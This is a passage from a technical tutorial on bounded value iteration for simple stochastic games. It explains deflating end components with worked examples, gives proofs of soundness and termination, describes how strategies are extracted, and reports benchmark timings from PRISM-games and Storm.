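U(p) = min( U(q), U(r) ) = min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6
U(q) = max( U(p), 0.3 )  = max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6
U(r) = max( U(p), 0.6 )  = max(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6
```

Deflating again changes nothing, because the best exit is still worth 0.6. The bound is now exact for r, but it stays at 0.6 for p and q. If play starts in p, the gap never falls below 0.3, so the algorithm never stops for any ε up to 0.3.

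The bound is correct but too loose, because it does not account for Minimizer's choice at p. Maximizer can reach the better exit only if Minimizer moves to r, and Minimizer can always move to q instead. The relevant exit for p and q is therefore the one from q, the best exit of the smaller component {p, q}. Deflating {p, q} lowers both bounds to 0.3.

Short descriptions of deflation tend not to specify which end components to deflate. Azeem and colleagues, for example, introduce it as reducing the upper bound in end components. A reader could easily take these to be the maximal ones, though the paper later explains that the method works on subsets of them. In an MDP where Maximizer owns every state, the distinction doesn't matter, because all states of an end component have the same value. In a game, the components to deflate must be found within the maximal end components. They are often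 smaller, and one maximal end component can contain several.

### Simple end components

Deflation relies on simple end components, in which every state has the same value as Maximizer's best exit. Maximizer can reach this exit with probability 1 unless Minimizer leaves first, which gives Maximizer at least as much. In the three-state game, {p, q} is simple because both states and the best exit have value 0.3. The other two end components, {p, r} and {p, q, r}, are not simple because their best exit has value 0.6 but p has value only 0.3.

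Some end components are both simple and bloated, but neither property implies the other. The set {p, q, r} is bloated but not simple. If Minimizer's exit to r and Maximizer's exit from q were both worth 0.3, {p, q} would be simple but not bloated, because a bloated component requires Minimizer's exit to be worth more than Maximizer's.

Eisentraut and colleagues prove that every bloated end component contains a simple one. In a bloated component, every exit that Minimizer has is of higher value than any state inside, so an optimal Minimizer never uses one. Fixing an optimal strategy for Minimizer leaves an MDP in which every state of the component still has an action that stays inside. A finite set with this property must contain an end component. Maximizer, the only player left, can move freely within that end component and use its best exit, so all the states there have the same value.

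If the values were known, simple end components would be easy to find:

1. At every Minimizer state, discard each action that is not optimal for Minimizer.
2. Compute the maximal end components of what remains.

The result is the set of maximal simple end components, those contained in no larger simple one. After the first step, Minimizer can choose only between actions of equal value, so its choices don't affect the outcome and the rest behaves like an MDP. In the three-state game, the first step discards the move from p to r. Play can then circulate between p and q, but it can't return to r after leaving it for p, so r is excluded and {p, q} remains.

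One maximal end component can split into several simple ones. If the game also has a Maximizer state t, connected to r in both directions and with no other action, then {p, q, r, t} is a maximal end component. Removing the move from p to r splits it into {p, q}, with value 0.3, and {r, t}, with value 0.6. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, point out that simple components inside the same maximal one can depend on each other's values, so in general they cannot be ordered and solved one at a time.

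### The search for candidates

The values aren't known, so the algorithm runs the same search using the current lower bound L. At every Minimizer state, it keeps only the actions that are best under L, and it treats the maximal end components of the remaining game as candidates for simple end components.

The upper bound U would be a poor guide for this search. In the three-state game, U starts at 1 everywhere, so both of Minimizer's moves at p look equally good and the search keeps both. The candidate is then the whole set {p, q, r}, and deflating it lowers U to 0.6 in all three states. Both moves still look equally good, so the search returns the same candidate in every later round.

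Deflation never changes the lower bound L, which converges to V in every game, including those with end components. If a Minimizer action has a higher value than the best action at its state, L eventually becomes accurate enough to show this, and the search discards that action from then on.

*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, by Azeem and colleagues, finds the smaller components from upper bounds in a different way. Their procedure takes a maximal end component, records Maximizer's best exit, removes the state that has it, and repeats the search on the end components among the remaining states. On the three-state game, it removes r first, finds {p, q}, and then records the exit from q. They use the recorded exits in a related algorithm that doesn't store a separate upper bound for each state. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability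 Games* (2019) deals with games where both players move at the same time. Its method also starts from a whole maximal end component and removes it in layers, lowering the upper bounds again for each layer. According to *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025), simple end components can't serve as the unit in such games, because good strategies may need to randomise.

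### The algorithm

Bounded value iteration keeps its main loop, and only the UPDATE step changes:

```
UPDATE(L, U)
    apply one Bellman update to L and one to U

    # search for candidates
    for every Minimizer state s:
        keep only the actions a with the lowest L(s, a)
    C := maximal end components of what remains, without the targets

    # deflate
    for every T in C:
        b := highest U(s, a) among Maximizer's exits from T   (0 if there are none)
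        for every s in T:   U(s) := min( U(s), b )
```

The discarded actions are ignored only during the search. The next Bellman update uses the complete game, including all of Minimizer's actions. The last part uses only Maximizer's exits in the original game.

The search for end components has to exclude the targets, although the pseudocode of Eisentraut and colleagues omits this condition. A target is an end component without exits, so deflating it would set its upper bound to 0, when its value is 1. Sinks need no exception because their value is 0.

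On the three-state game, the algorithm starts with L = 0 and U = 1 in all three states. In round 1, the Bellman update raises L(q) to 0.3 and L(r) to 0.6 and leaves U unchanged. At p, Minimizer's move to q has the lower bound 0.3 and the move to r has 0.6, so the search keeps only the move to q. The only candidate outside the targets and sinks is {p, q}. Maximizer's one exit from it is worth 0.3, so deflation lowers U(p) and U(q) to 0.3.

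The bound for r is still 1 after round 1 because r was not in the candidate. In round 2, the Bellman update sets it to 0.6, the maximum of 0.3 for returning to p, which is p's new upper bound, and 0.6 for leaving.

| Round | L(p) | L(q) | L(r) | Candidate | U(p) | U(q) | U(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | {p, q} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | {p, q} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

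All the bounds are exact after two rounds. The upper bound of r fell because an ordinary Bellman update used the reduced upper bound of p, not because deflation was applied to r. Upper bounds generally fall this way at states outside the end components that block convergence.

Deflation also works when Minimizer can leave the end component. Křetínský and colleagues describe an end component of two states, one where Maximizer can leave for a value of 0.1 and one where Minimizer can leave for a value of 0.8. Without deflation, both upper bounds settle at 0.8, the value of Minimizer's exit, although both states are worth only 0.1. With deflation, the search in round 1 compares the lower bounds of Minimizer's actions, which are 0.1 for staying and 0.8 for leaving, and keeps the staying action. Both upper bounds then drop immediately to 0.1, the value of Maximizer's only exit.

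If Maximizer has no exit from a candidate, a single deflation gives the exact answer. The previous section had a Minimizer state that could loop forever or take an even chance between the target and a sink, and its upper bound stayed at 1/2. The lower bound of looping is 0, so the search keeps the loop and finds a candidate without Maximizer exits. Deflation then lowers the state's upper bound to 0 in round 1.

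### Deflating the same component repeatedly

In the three-state game, one deflation of {p, q} was enough because the exit from q can't lead back into the component. When an exit can lead back, its upper bound depends on the bounds that deflation has just lowered, so deflating again lowers those bounds further.

In the MDP with states s and t from the previous section, the only exit is action c at t, which leads to the target, a sink or back to t with probability 1/3 each. Both states belong to Maximizer, so the search discards nothing and returns {s, t} in every round. In round 1, the exit has the upper bound 1/3 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3, and deflation lowers the upper bounds of both states to 2/3. The exit's upper bound is 1/3 + 1/3 · 2/3 = 5/9 in round 2 and 14/27 in round 3. The collapsed model has the same upper bounds in each round.

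Křetínský and colleagues describe deflating a component as equivalent to collapsing it, performing one update on the merged state, copying the result to all the component's states and then undoing the merge. For a fixed simple component, this is as effective as a permanent merge. Deflation is better when the algorithm has picked the wrong component, because the merge is undone.

### When the lower bound proposes the wrong component

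In the first run, L was accurate enough after one round to rank Minimizer's moves correctly. In a larger game, the better exit may lead to states whose values the algorithm learns slowly. Suppose that leaving from r now leads to a waiting state w. The only action at w reaches the target with probability 0.12 and a sink with probability 0.08, and otherwise returns to w. The value of w is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, so p, q and r have the same values as before. But the lower bound of w rises only gradually, from 0.12 to 0.216 to 0.293, and its upper bound falls from 0.92 to 0.856 to 0.805.

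At first, the exit from r looks worse for Maximizer than the exit from q. Minimizer therefore appears to do best by moving to r, and the search proposes {p, r}, which is not simple:

| Round | L(q) | L(r) | Candidate | U(p) | U(q) | U(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | {p, r} | 0.920 | 1 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.120 | {p, r} | 0.856 | 0.920 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.216 | {p, r} | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.805 |
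| 4 | 0.3 | 0.293 | {p, r} | 0.764 | 0.805 | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.354 | {p, q} | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.764 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.403 | {p, q} | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.731 |

For the first four rounds, the algorithm deflates the wrong component. The upper bounds are loose but stay correct, since the values of p, q and r are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. In round 5, L(r) rises above L(q), so the search discards the move from p to r instead of the move to q. The candidate changes to {p, q}, and the upper bounds of p and q fall to their exact value in one step. From then on, the bound for r follows the bound for w down to 0.6.

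The mistaken candidate did no harm because it was still an end component of the game. The search only deletes actions, so if play can circulate in a set after the deletions, it can also do so in the full game. A poor lower bound can therefore produce a candidate that isn't simple, but every candidate is an end component. Maximizer's best exit limits the value of every end component without targets, whether or not it is simple. Eisentraut and colleagues use this to prove that deflation is sound.

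Permanently merging p and r in round 1 would have given a wrong answer. The merge deletes Minimizer's move from p to q and leaves a state whose only exit leads to w. That state has the value 0.6, and q can also get 0.6 by moving to it. Both bounds for p and q would converge to 0.6, and the algorithm would report this value as guaranteed when the true value is 0.3. The later rise of L(r) couldn't correct the mistake, because the action that Minimizer needs would no longer exist.

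Each deflation, by contrast, is valid whichever exit turns out to be better, and the next search starts again from the full game. Only U changes permanently, and it either moves closer to V or stays the same. The algorithm does not need to establish that its current candidate is simple.

### Exits with equal values

This matters most when two exits have the same value. Suppose that leaving from q is now also worth 0.6, with the outcome decided in one step, while leaving from r still leads to w. All three states then have value 0.6, and {p, q, r} is simple. The lower bound for r approaches 0.6 without reaching it, whereas L(q) equals 0.6 from round 1. The search therefore finds {p, r} in every round and never the full component.

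The bounds still converge. After n rounds, deflation has lowered U(p) and U(r) to the upper bound of w, which is 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.8^n. State q isn't in the candidate, but its Bellman update takes the larger of U(p) and 0.6, so U(q) reaches the same value one round later. An algorithm that waited for proof before merging would never merge here, because the upper bound of w stays above 0.6 and its lower bound stays below.

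Ties in L cause no difficulty either. If both exits led to parts of the game where the bounds converge slowly, L might stay at 0 at q and r for several rounds. The search would then keep both of Minimizer's moves and return {p, q, r} as the candidate. Deflating it would lower the upper bounds of all three states to that of the better exit, which is correct but looser than necessary. Once L differs between the exits, the search finds a smaller component.

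### Combining deflation with collapsing

Collapsing is still safe once the bounds show which exit is worth more, and Eisentraut and colleagues note that it can be combined with deflation. In the game with the waiting state, the exit from q has an upper bound of 0.3 from the start. After round 4, the lower bound of w is 0.354, so the exit from r is certainly worth more. The algorithm may then permanently merge p and q and delete the move from p to r. In the original three-state game, it may do so after round 1.

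PET2, a tool for verifying probabilistic systems, uses a related combination (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024, *Playing Games with your PET*). It permanently merges end components that a single player controls and deflates candidates in the rest of the game. It computes the maximal end components only once, since the graph doesn't change, and then looks for candidates inside each of them. This is safe because every candidate is an end component of the original game and so lies inside a maximal one. PET2 also skips the search in some rounds, which delays progress on U but can't make it wrong.

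### A better lower bound can give a worse upper bound

Because the candidates change with the lower bound L, a more accurate L can give a looser upper bound for some states in a given round. This happens in round 5 of the table for the game with the waiting state, where the improved L moved r out of the candidate and U(r) stayed at 0.764. If L had been less accurate and the search had proposed {p, r} again, deflation would have lowered U(r) to 0.731, the upper bound of w at that point. The more accurate L did, however, give far tighter upper bounds for p and q.

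Eisentraut and colleagues noticed this only after the 2018 conference paper, which had assumed that the bounds converge to a pair that one more round would leave unchanged. A standard theorem would guarantee this if each round were continuous, meaning that small changes in the input bounds cause only small changes in the output bounds. Deflation is not continuous where a tiny change in L swaps one candidate for another, as happens here when L(r) passes L(q). They repaired the argument by showing that the swapping stops, because after finitely many rounds L no longer changes which of Minimizer's actions the search keeps.

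## Why are the bounds always correct, and why does the algorithm stop?

Deflation needs one proof that it never pushes U below V and another that it brings U down to V in the limit. Both are needed because upper bounds that stay at 1 forever are correct but can keep the loop from stopping, while permanently merging p and r, as in the previous section, makes the loop stop with a wrong answer.

### Why no state is worth more than the best exit

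As claimed earlier, no state in an end component T without targets has a higher value than Maximizer's best exit. To prove this, let Minimizer stay in T until Maximizer takes an exit a at a state s, and play optimally from then on. The probability of reaching a target after the exit is at most V(s, a), which is at most the value of the best exit. This also holds for exits that may lead back into T, because V(s, a) already includes the value of the states to which play may return.

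V is unknown, so the algorithm uses the current upper bounds of the exits. Suppose one exit has value 0.5 and upper bound 0.55, and another has value 0.4 and upper bound 0.7. Deflation lowers the component's upper bound to 0.7, the bound of the worse exit. This bound is loose but correct, because the highest upper bound among the exits can't be lower than the highest value among them.

The rest of the proof is by induction over the rounds. At the start, L ≤ V ≤ U. Bellman updates preserve both inequalities, and so does deflation, because every candidate is an end component of the full game.

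### Which sets are safe to deflate

The proof requires that Minimizer can stay in T and that staying never reaches a target. Eisentraut and colleagues state their soundness lemma for any set of states, without either condition, and in that form it is false. For example, a Minimizer state whose only action leads to the target has value 1. But the set containing only that state has no Maximizer exit, so deflating it would set the upper bound to 0.

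The convention for missing exits isn't the only cause of incorrect bounds. Suppose a Maximizer state can leave for a value of 0.3 or move to a Minimizer state whose only action reaches the target with probability 0.8 and a sink otherwise. Both states have value 0.8, but deflating the pair would lower their upper bounds to 0.3. The lemma's proof assumes that no state's value exceeds that of the best exit. This is true in an end component without targets, but this pair isn't an end component because Minimizer can't stay in it.

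The 2018 version by Kelmendi and colleagues restricts the lemma to end components, which rules out both examples. The broader wording doesn't affect the algorithm, because it deflates only end components. Both versions still allow the targets, which the search must exclude, as the previous section explained.

Following the pseudocode in either paper literally can produce a false guarantee, because the search for end components then includes the targets. In the one-state chain with the 0.98 loop, round 1 would lower the target's upper bound to 0, and the chain's upper bound would then shrink towards 0 instead of 0.5. After 54 rounds the lower bound would be 0.332 and the upper bound 0.339, so with ε = 0.01 the algorithm would stop and return an interval that misses the true value, 0.5. Leaving the targets out of the search fixes this. Excluding each target by itself is enough, because a target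 leads only to itself, so no larger end component can contain it.

Křetínský and colleagues give a version of deflation that needs no exception for targets. They define the staying value of a state as its value in a game restricted to the component, where nobody can leave. A state in a simple end component is worth at most the larger of its staying value and Maximizer's best exit. For reachability, the staying value is 1 at a target and 0 in every other simple end component, so the formula leaves targets alone and otherwise gives ordinary deflation. It also covers other objectives. If Maximizer wants to avoid certain states, for example, staying forever in a component without them is worth 1, so lowering the bound to the best exit would be wrong.

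### An upper bound that anyone can check

Deflation also preserves the property that one more Bellman update would not raise any upper bound. That is, B(U) ≤ U in every state, where B(U) is the result of a Bellman update on the bounds U. This holds at the start, where every bound is 1 except at the sinks, and Bellman updates preserve it because they preserve order.

Deflation preserves the property that an update never raises U. After deflation, every state in T has an upper bound of at most b, the upper bound of the best exit. A Minimizer state in T has a staying action whose successors all have bounds of at most b, so its next update gives at most b. At a Maximizer state in T, the staying actions give at most b for the same reason, and the exits give at most b because b is the highest of their upper bounds. Outside T, reducing the successors' upper bounds can only lower the next update.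 U therefore never rises from one round to the next.

The property also makes the final U a certificate. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025)) shows that in an MDP, any assignment x of probabilities to states with B(x) ≤ x is a valid upper bound. The same is true in a game, and the proof is short:

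1. Let Minimizer always choose an action with the lowest average x over its successors.
2. Whatever Maximizer does, the expected value of x at the current state never rises, since every step leads to an average of at most x(s).
3. After any number of steps, this expected value is at least the probability of having reached a target, because x is 1 at targets and at least 0 elsewhere.
4. The probability of ever reaching a target from s is therefore at most x(s).

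A separate program can thus check a returned U with one Bellman update per state, without repeating the search for end components or trusting the code that did it. In the three-state game, the final bounds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 for p, q and r pass because the update leaves them unchanged. The bounds from the faulty run on the chain would fail, because a Bellman update assigns 1 to the target and the run had given it 0.

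The reverse test, x ≤ B(x), does not prove that x is a lower bound. Suppose Maximizer owns a state with a loop and an exit worth 1/2. The estimate 1 passes this test because the loop leads back to a state with estimate 1, but the true value is 1/2. L is still a lower bound, because value iteration starts it at 0 outside the targets and never raises it above V.

### Minimizer's bad actions drop out

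L converges to V in every game, so the loop stops if U also converges to V. U never increases and is always at least V, so it has a limit, U*. The remaining step is to show that U* = V.

As noted in the previous section, L eventually becomes accurate enough that the lower bound of any suboptimal Minimizer action exceeds the value of its state. From then on, the search always discards that action, because an optimal action's lower bound can't exceed that value. The game has finitely many actions, so there is a round N after which the search keeps only optimal Minimizer actions. In the game with the waiting state, N was 5.

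After round N, every candidate is a simple end component. Let s be a state with the lowest value, v, in the candidate, and take any of the staying actions at s that hold the candidate together. If Minimizer owns s, the action is optimal and has value v. If Maximizer owns s, the action has value at most v, because V(s) is the maximum over all actions at s. The action's value is therefore at most v in both cases, and it is an average of successor values that are all at least v, so every successor has value v. Repeating the argument from each successor shows that every state in the candidate has value v. As shown above, v can't exceed the value of the best exit, and it can't be lower, because Maximizer can always take that exit. If Maximizer has no exit, v is 0.

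### Does another round change the limit?

Kelmendi and colleagues' 2018 proof of termination has a gap. It supposes that U* is still above V somewhere and seeks a contradiction by showing that one more round of the algorithm would lower U*. But the algorithm never performs a round on U*, because it only produces bounds that converge to U*.

The argument by contradiction works only if the rule is continuous, which here means that applying it to the limit of a sequence gives the limit of the results. A simple example shows why. Let a rule replace any number u > 1 by (u + 1)/2, and replace 1 by 0. Starting from 2, it gives 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with limit 1. Applying the rule to 1 gives 0, yet the sequence never gets below 1.

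A round with deflation isn't continuous, because the candidates change with L, and the discontinuity can occur at the limit itself. In the game where both exits are worth 0.6, the search finds {p, r} in every round, but it would find {p, q, r} if it used V instead of L. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) writes a round as an operator on U with L as a parameter, so whenever L changes, the algorithm may be applying a different operator.

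The repair by Eisentraut and colleagues relies on the fact that the candidates stop changing after finitely many rounds. From then on, the algorithm deflates the same components in every round. This is a continuous operation, so the rest of the argument can follow the proof of Kleene's fixpoint theorem, a standard result on the limits of repeated continuous, order-preserving operations.

This works if each Minimizer state has only one optimal action, but ties can make the choice alternate forever. Take the three-state game again, and let the exit from q lead to a new state x. From x, play reaches the target with probability 1/4, a sink with probability 1/4, and otherwise a state x′, which leads straight back to x. Let the exit from r lead to a state y, which leads straight to x. Both exits are worth 1/2, but news from x reaches r one round later than it reaches q, and L(x) rises only in every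 other round:

| Round | L(q) | L(r) | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | {p, q, r} |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | {p, r} |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | {p, q, r} |
| 4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | {p, r} |
| 5 | 3/8 | 3/8 | {p, q, r} |
| 6 | 7/16 | 3/8 | {p, r} |

Minimizer's moves to q and r are both optimal, so neither ever drops out permanently, and the list of candidates never stops changing.

The theorem still holds, because the proof doesn't need the list of candidates to settle. A finite game has only finitely many possible lists, so at least one occurs in infinitely many rounds. In each of those rounds after round N, the algorithm applies the same continuous operation to U, made up of averages, maxima and minima. The operation's inputs and outputs both approach U*, so by continuity it leaves U* unchanged.

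The 2023 generalisation by Křetínský and colleagues also does not require choices to settle. The strategies that guide the search may keep changing, as long as all of them are optimal from some round on. For games in which both players move at once, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* proves that its version of deflation is continuous, so Kleene's theorem applies directly.

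### Why no gap can remain

Since a round with the recurring list leaves U* unchanged, two facts follow:

- U* solves the Bellman equations. A Bellman update can't raise U*, and if it lowered U* anywhere, deflation couldn't raise it again.
- In every candidate on the list, no state has a U* above that of Maximizer's best exit. Otherwise deflation would lower it.

Suppose that U* exceeds V somewhere. Let d be the largest value of U* − V, and let X be the set of states where U* − V = d. The largest-gap argument from the section on why the bound gets stuck shows that no optimal action of Minimizer leaves X, and that no action with the highest U* at a Maximizer state does either.

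In the three-state game with exits worth 0.3 and 0.6, if U* were 1 at p, q and r, X would be {p, q}. The candidate after round N is also {p, q}, and its only Maximizer exit is worth 0.3. Deflation would therefore lower the bounds at p and q, so 1 can't be their limit.

A general proof must also deal with exits that lead from one part of X to another. Suppose the game had another end component whose only exit led to p. If all the bounds were 1, deflating this component would change nothing, because the bound on its exit would also be 1. Its bound can fall only after the bound at p has fallen. The proof must show that at least one component in X does not depend on another in this way.

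Take any candidate T on the list that contains a state of X. All states of T have the same value v, so those in X have U* = v + d, and no state of T has a higher U*. Maximizer's best exit from T must then have a U* of at least v + d. The state where Maximizer takes this exit has a U* at least as high as the exit's, so it also has U* = v + d and belongs to X. The exit has the highest U* of all the actions in that state, so it can't leave X.

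Now let play start in X and let the players behave as follows:

- Outside the candidates, Minimizer uses actions that the search keeps and Maximizer uses actions with the highest U*.
- Inside a candidate, both choose at random among the staying actions that hold it together, until play reaches the owner of the best exit. Maximizer then takes that exit.

Play may pass through states outside X while it crosses a candidate, but it always comes back to X, so it never reaches a target or a sink. In a finite game, play must eventually settle in some end component. Minimizer uses only actions that the search keeps, so this end component lies inside one of the candidates. But play can't settle there, because Maximizer repeatedly takes the candidate's best exit, and each attempt has a positive probability of leaving the candidate. This contradiction shows that d = 0, so U* = V. The difference U(s0)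 − L(s0) therefore falls below every ε > 0, and the loop stops.

The proof uses only the fact that the search runs infinitely often, so an implementation may skip it in some rounds, as Kelmendi and colleagues note. The proof gives no limit on the number of rounds. Round N can come very late if two of Minimizer's actions have almost the same value, since L must become accurate enough to tell them apart.

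### A strategy for Minimizer

Users usually want strategies as well as a number. When the loop stops, Minimizer can choose the action with the lowest upper bound in each of its states. By the proof that U is a certificate, this strategy keeps the probability of reaching a target from s0 at or below U(s0), whatever Maximizer does. Since U(s0) < L(s0) + ε, the strategy is within ε of optimal.

After five rounds of the courier game, the adversary compares 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.85 = 0.825 for blocking the gate with 0.9 for opening it, so it blocks. The upper bound guarantees that the robot then arrives with probability at most 0.85. The actual probability is 0.8, so this strategy is already optimal, although the bound isn't yet exact.

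### A strategy for Maximizer

Maximizer's corresponding rule is to choose the action with the highest lower bound. In the courier game after five rounds, this rule sends the robot into the corridor, since 0.75 is more than 0.6. This guarantees an arrival probability of at least 0.75.

The rule can fail when several actions tie. In the earlier example, two Maximizer states each offer "exit", which leads to the target, and "stay", which leads to the other state. L is exact after one round, but a Maximizer who breaks ties by always staying never reaches the target.

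If Maximizer follows the highest L, the expected value of L at the current state never falls. This mirrors Minimizer's guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that play reaches a target. In the example, L stays at 1 while play moves back and forth between two non-target states. Minimizer doesn't have this problem, because Minimizer wants play never to reach a target.

Maximizer therefore needs actions that have a high L and also make progress. Eisentraut and colleagues find them by searching backwards from the targets:

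```
R := the targets
repeat
    for every Maximizer state s outside R:
        if some action with the highest L(s, a) may lead into R:
            record that action as the choice at s, and add s to R
    for every Minimizer state s outside R:
        if every action of s may lead into R:
            add s to R
until R stops growing
```

The condition for Minimizer's states must hold for every action because Maximizer can't control which one Minimizer takes. The search adds every state whose value is positive. In the remaining states, Maximizer can't win against an optimal opponent, so Maximizer can choose any action there.

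In the two-state example, the search starts from the target and finds that "exit" may lead into R, so it records "exit" in at least one state. Depending on its order, the search may record "stay" in the other state, which is harmless because "stay" then leads to a state where "exit" is recorded.

The recorded actions give every state in R a path to a target that Minimizer can't block completely. If the game has n states and its smallest transition probability is p, play from any state of R reaches a target within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. This probability is positive, so play can't keep visiting undecided states of R forever. Play eventually reaches either a target, where L is 1, or a state of value 0, where L is 0. The expected value of L hasn't fallen, so the probability of reaching a target is at least L(s0), which is more than V(s0) − ε.

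Eisentraut and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Maximizer could choose at random among all the tied actions, which takes two moves on average instead of one in the two-state example. Maximizer could also follow the whole history of lower bounds, using L_n for the first move, L_{n−1} for the next and so on. With one step left, only "exit" is optimal in the example, so this strategy reaches the target. However, Maximizer then has to count its moves, and the algorithm has to store the bounds of every round.

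Křetínský and colleagues prove that a simpler rule also works if the algorithm tracks its choices during value iteration. The algorithm changes a state's action only when another action is strictly better. In the example, "exit" is the only best action in round 1, because the estimate of the other state is still 0. When "stay" becomes equally good in round 2, the algorithm keeps "exit".

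## How long does it take in practice?

The running time depends on the number of rounds needed and the work in each one. Deflation adds work to a round because searching for end components takes longer than a Bellman update. The number of rounds depends mainly on the model's probabilities and can be very large even for a small model.

### Timings on four games

Eisentraut and colleagues extended the experiments of the 2018 conference paper. They added deflation to PRISM-games, the branch of PRISM that handles games, and also a variant that simulates plays instead of updating every state. They compared both with the value iteration in PRISM-games, which computes only a lower bound and uses the usual stopping rule. Every program ran on one core of a server, with a precision of one in a million and a 15-minute time limit. Because the simulations are random, their times are averages over 20 runs.

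The games were the PRISM-games case studies that ask for a reachability probability, plus the cloud model described earlier. In "mdsm", households share an energy-management scheme, and there is one question for each of two players. In "cdmsn", agents try to agree on one of several sites, and in "teamform" they form teams to carry out tasks. Times are in seconds:

| Model | States | Maximal simple end components | No guarantee | Deflation | Simulation | States simulated |
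|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm, player 1 | 62,245 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 895 |
| mdsm, player 2 | 62,245 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 28 | 471 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1,213 |
| teamform, N = 3 | 12,476 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 102 | 7,337 |
| teamform, N = 4 | 96,666 | 0 | 10 | 14 | over 900 | |
| cloud, N = 5 | 8,842 | 4,421 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 1,311 |
| cloud, N = 6 | 34,954 | 17,477 | 9 | 123 | 12 | 768 |

On the models other than cloud, deflation took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as value iteration without a guarantee. On the larger cloud model, it took almost 14 times as long. The number of end components seems to matter more than the number of states. The teamform model with N = 4 has nearly three times as many states as the larger cloud model but no simple end components, and deflation finished it in 14 seconds.

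Four models are a small sample, and teamform is a poor test because, according to the article's appendix, PRISM's preliminary graph analysis solves it before value iteration starts. The cloud model is therefore the only real evidence of how well deflation works with many end components.

### Deflating less often

The 123 seconds for the cloud model already include a shortcut. The program searched for candidates and deflated them only in every tenth round. With a search in every round, it didn't finish within 15 minutes. Eisentraut and colleagues tried four intervals on this model:

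| Rounds between searches | Deflation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 900 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 123 s | 12 s |
| 100 | 123 s | 25 s |
| 1,000 | 117 s | 255 s |

Skipping searches is safe, as the previous section showed, but the upper bound of a bloated component can't fall to that of its best exit until the next deflation. This hurts the simulations most, because they keep running into the same component. An interval of ten was close to the best for every combination of model and algorithm, so the other experiments use it.

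Two other ideas, merging a component permanently once the bounds prove that this is safe and making simulated plays prefer exits when actions tie, brought no significant gain. In both cases the extra checks took about as much time as they saved.

### Simulating plays

The simulation-based variant extends the algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues from MDPs to games. It replaces the UPDATE step of bounded value iteration with the following:

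```
UPDATE(L, U) by simulation
    s := s0,  run := [s0]
    repeat
        if s belongs to Maximizer:  a := an action with the highest U(s, a)
        if s belongs to Minimizer:  a := an action with the lowest L(s, a)
        s := a random successor under a,  and append s to run
    until s is a target, or the run is more than twice as long
          as the number of states explored so far
    if the run did not end in a target:
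        search for candidates among the states of the run, and deflate them
    apply a Bellman update to each state of the run, from the last to the first
```

In each run, each player takes the action that could still turn out best given the current bounds, choosing randomly if there is a tie. If the action is as good as it looks, its value matters for the answer. Otherwise, the update after the run corrects its bound, and that player chooses another action in later runs.

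Suppose the initial state belongs to Maximizer and has two actions. Action a always leads into a corridor of 1,000 states that ends at the target. Action b leads to a sink with probability 1/2 and to a region of a billion states with probability 1/2. All upper bounds start at 1, so the first run picks an action at random. Suppose it picks b and lands in the sink. The run loops there until it becomes too long. The search then finds an end component without exits, so deflation sets its upper bound to 0, which lowers the upper bound of b to 1/2.

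The second run takes a, which still has the upper bound 1, and reaches the target. The updates then go backwards along the run, so the lower bound 1 gets from the last corridor state to the initial state in one pass, and the algorithm stops with the exact answer after two runs. Ordinary value iteration would need 1,001 rounds to carry the 1 back to the start, and it would have to store bounds for the billion states that the simulation never visited.

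The guarantee still holds because every unvisited state keeps the bounds 0 and 1, which are correct for any state. If play reaches the unvisited states with probability at most one in a billion, those states widen the gap between the bounds at the initial state by at most one in a billion.

When choosing a successor, the program can also multiply each transition probability by the successor's current gap U − L. Runs then tend to visit states that are both likely and still uncertain, and they never enter a state whose bounds already agree.

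The heuristic test for a stuck run sometimes cuts off a run that would have reached the target, but the bounds remain valid because the search deflates only actual end components. The algorithm stops with probability 1 for every ε > 0. The proof applies the largest-gap argument from earlier sections to the states that the simulations visit infinitely often.

### Deflation and collapsing on MDPs

Few game models exist for testing, so Eisentraut and colleagues also ran their programs on MDPs, where collapsing works too. This allows a direct comparison between the two ways of treating end components. "Collapsing" is the method of Haddad and Monmege as implemented in PRISM, and "simulation with collapsing" is the program of Brázdil and colleagues. The last two columns are value iteration without guarantees, in PRISM's explicit engine and in Storm. Times are in seconds:

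| Model | States | Deflation | Collapsing | Simulation with deflation | Simulation with collapsing | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire, deadline 260 | 15,255,584 | 894 | 621 | 5 | 4 | 617 | 186 |
| wlan, 6 and 2 | 5,007,666 | 715 | 691 | 5 | 4 | 760 | 53 |
| zeroconf, 10 and 1,000 | 3,001,911 | 282 | 170 | 8 | 10 | 155 | 27 |
| leader, six processors | 237,656 | 20 | 14 | 50 | over 900 | 8 | 3 |
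| csma, 3 and 2 | 36,850 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 12 | 3 | under 1 |
| mer, failure rate 0.0001 | 8,862,064 | over 900 | over 900 | 73 | 15 | 629 | 145 |
| mer, failure rate 0.1 | 8,862,064 | over 900 | over 900 | over 900 | over 900 | 571 | 146 |

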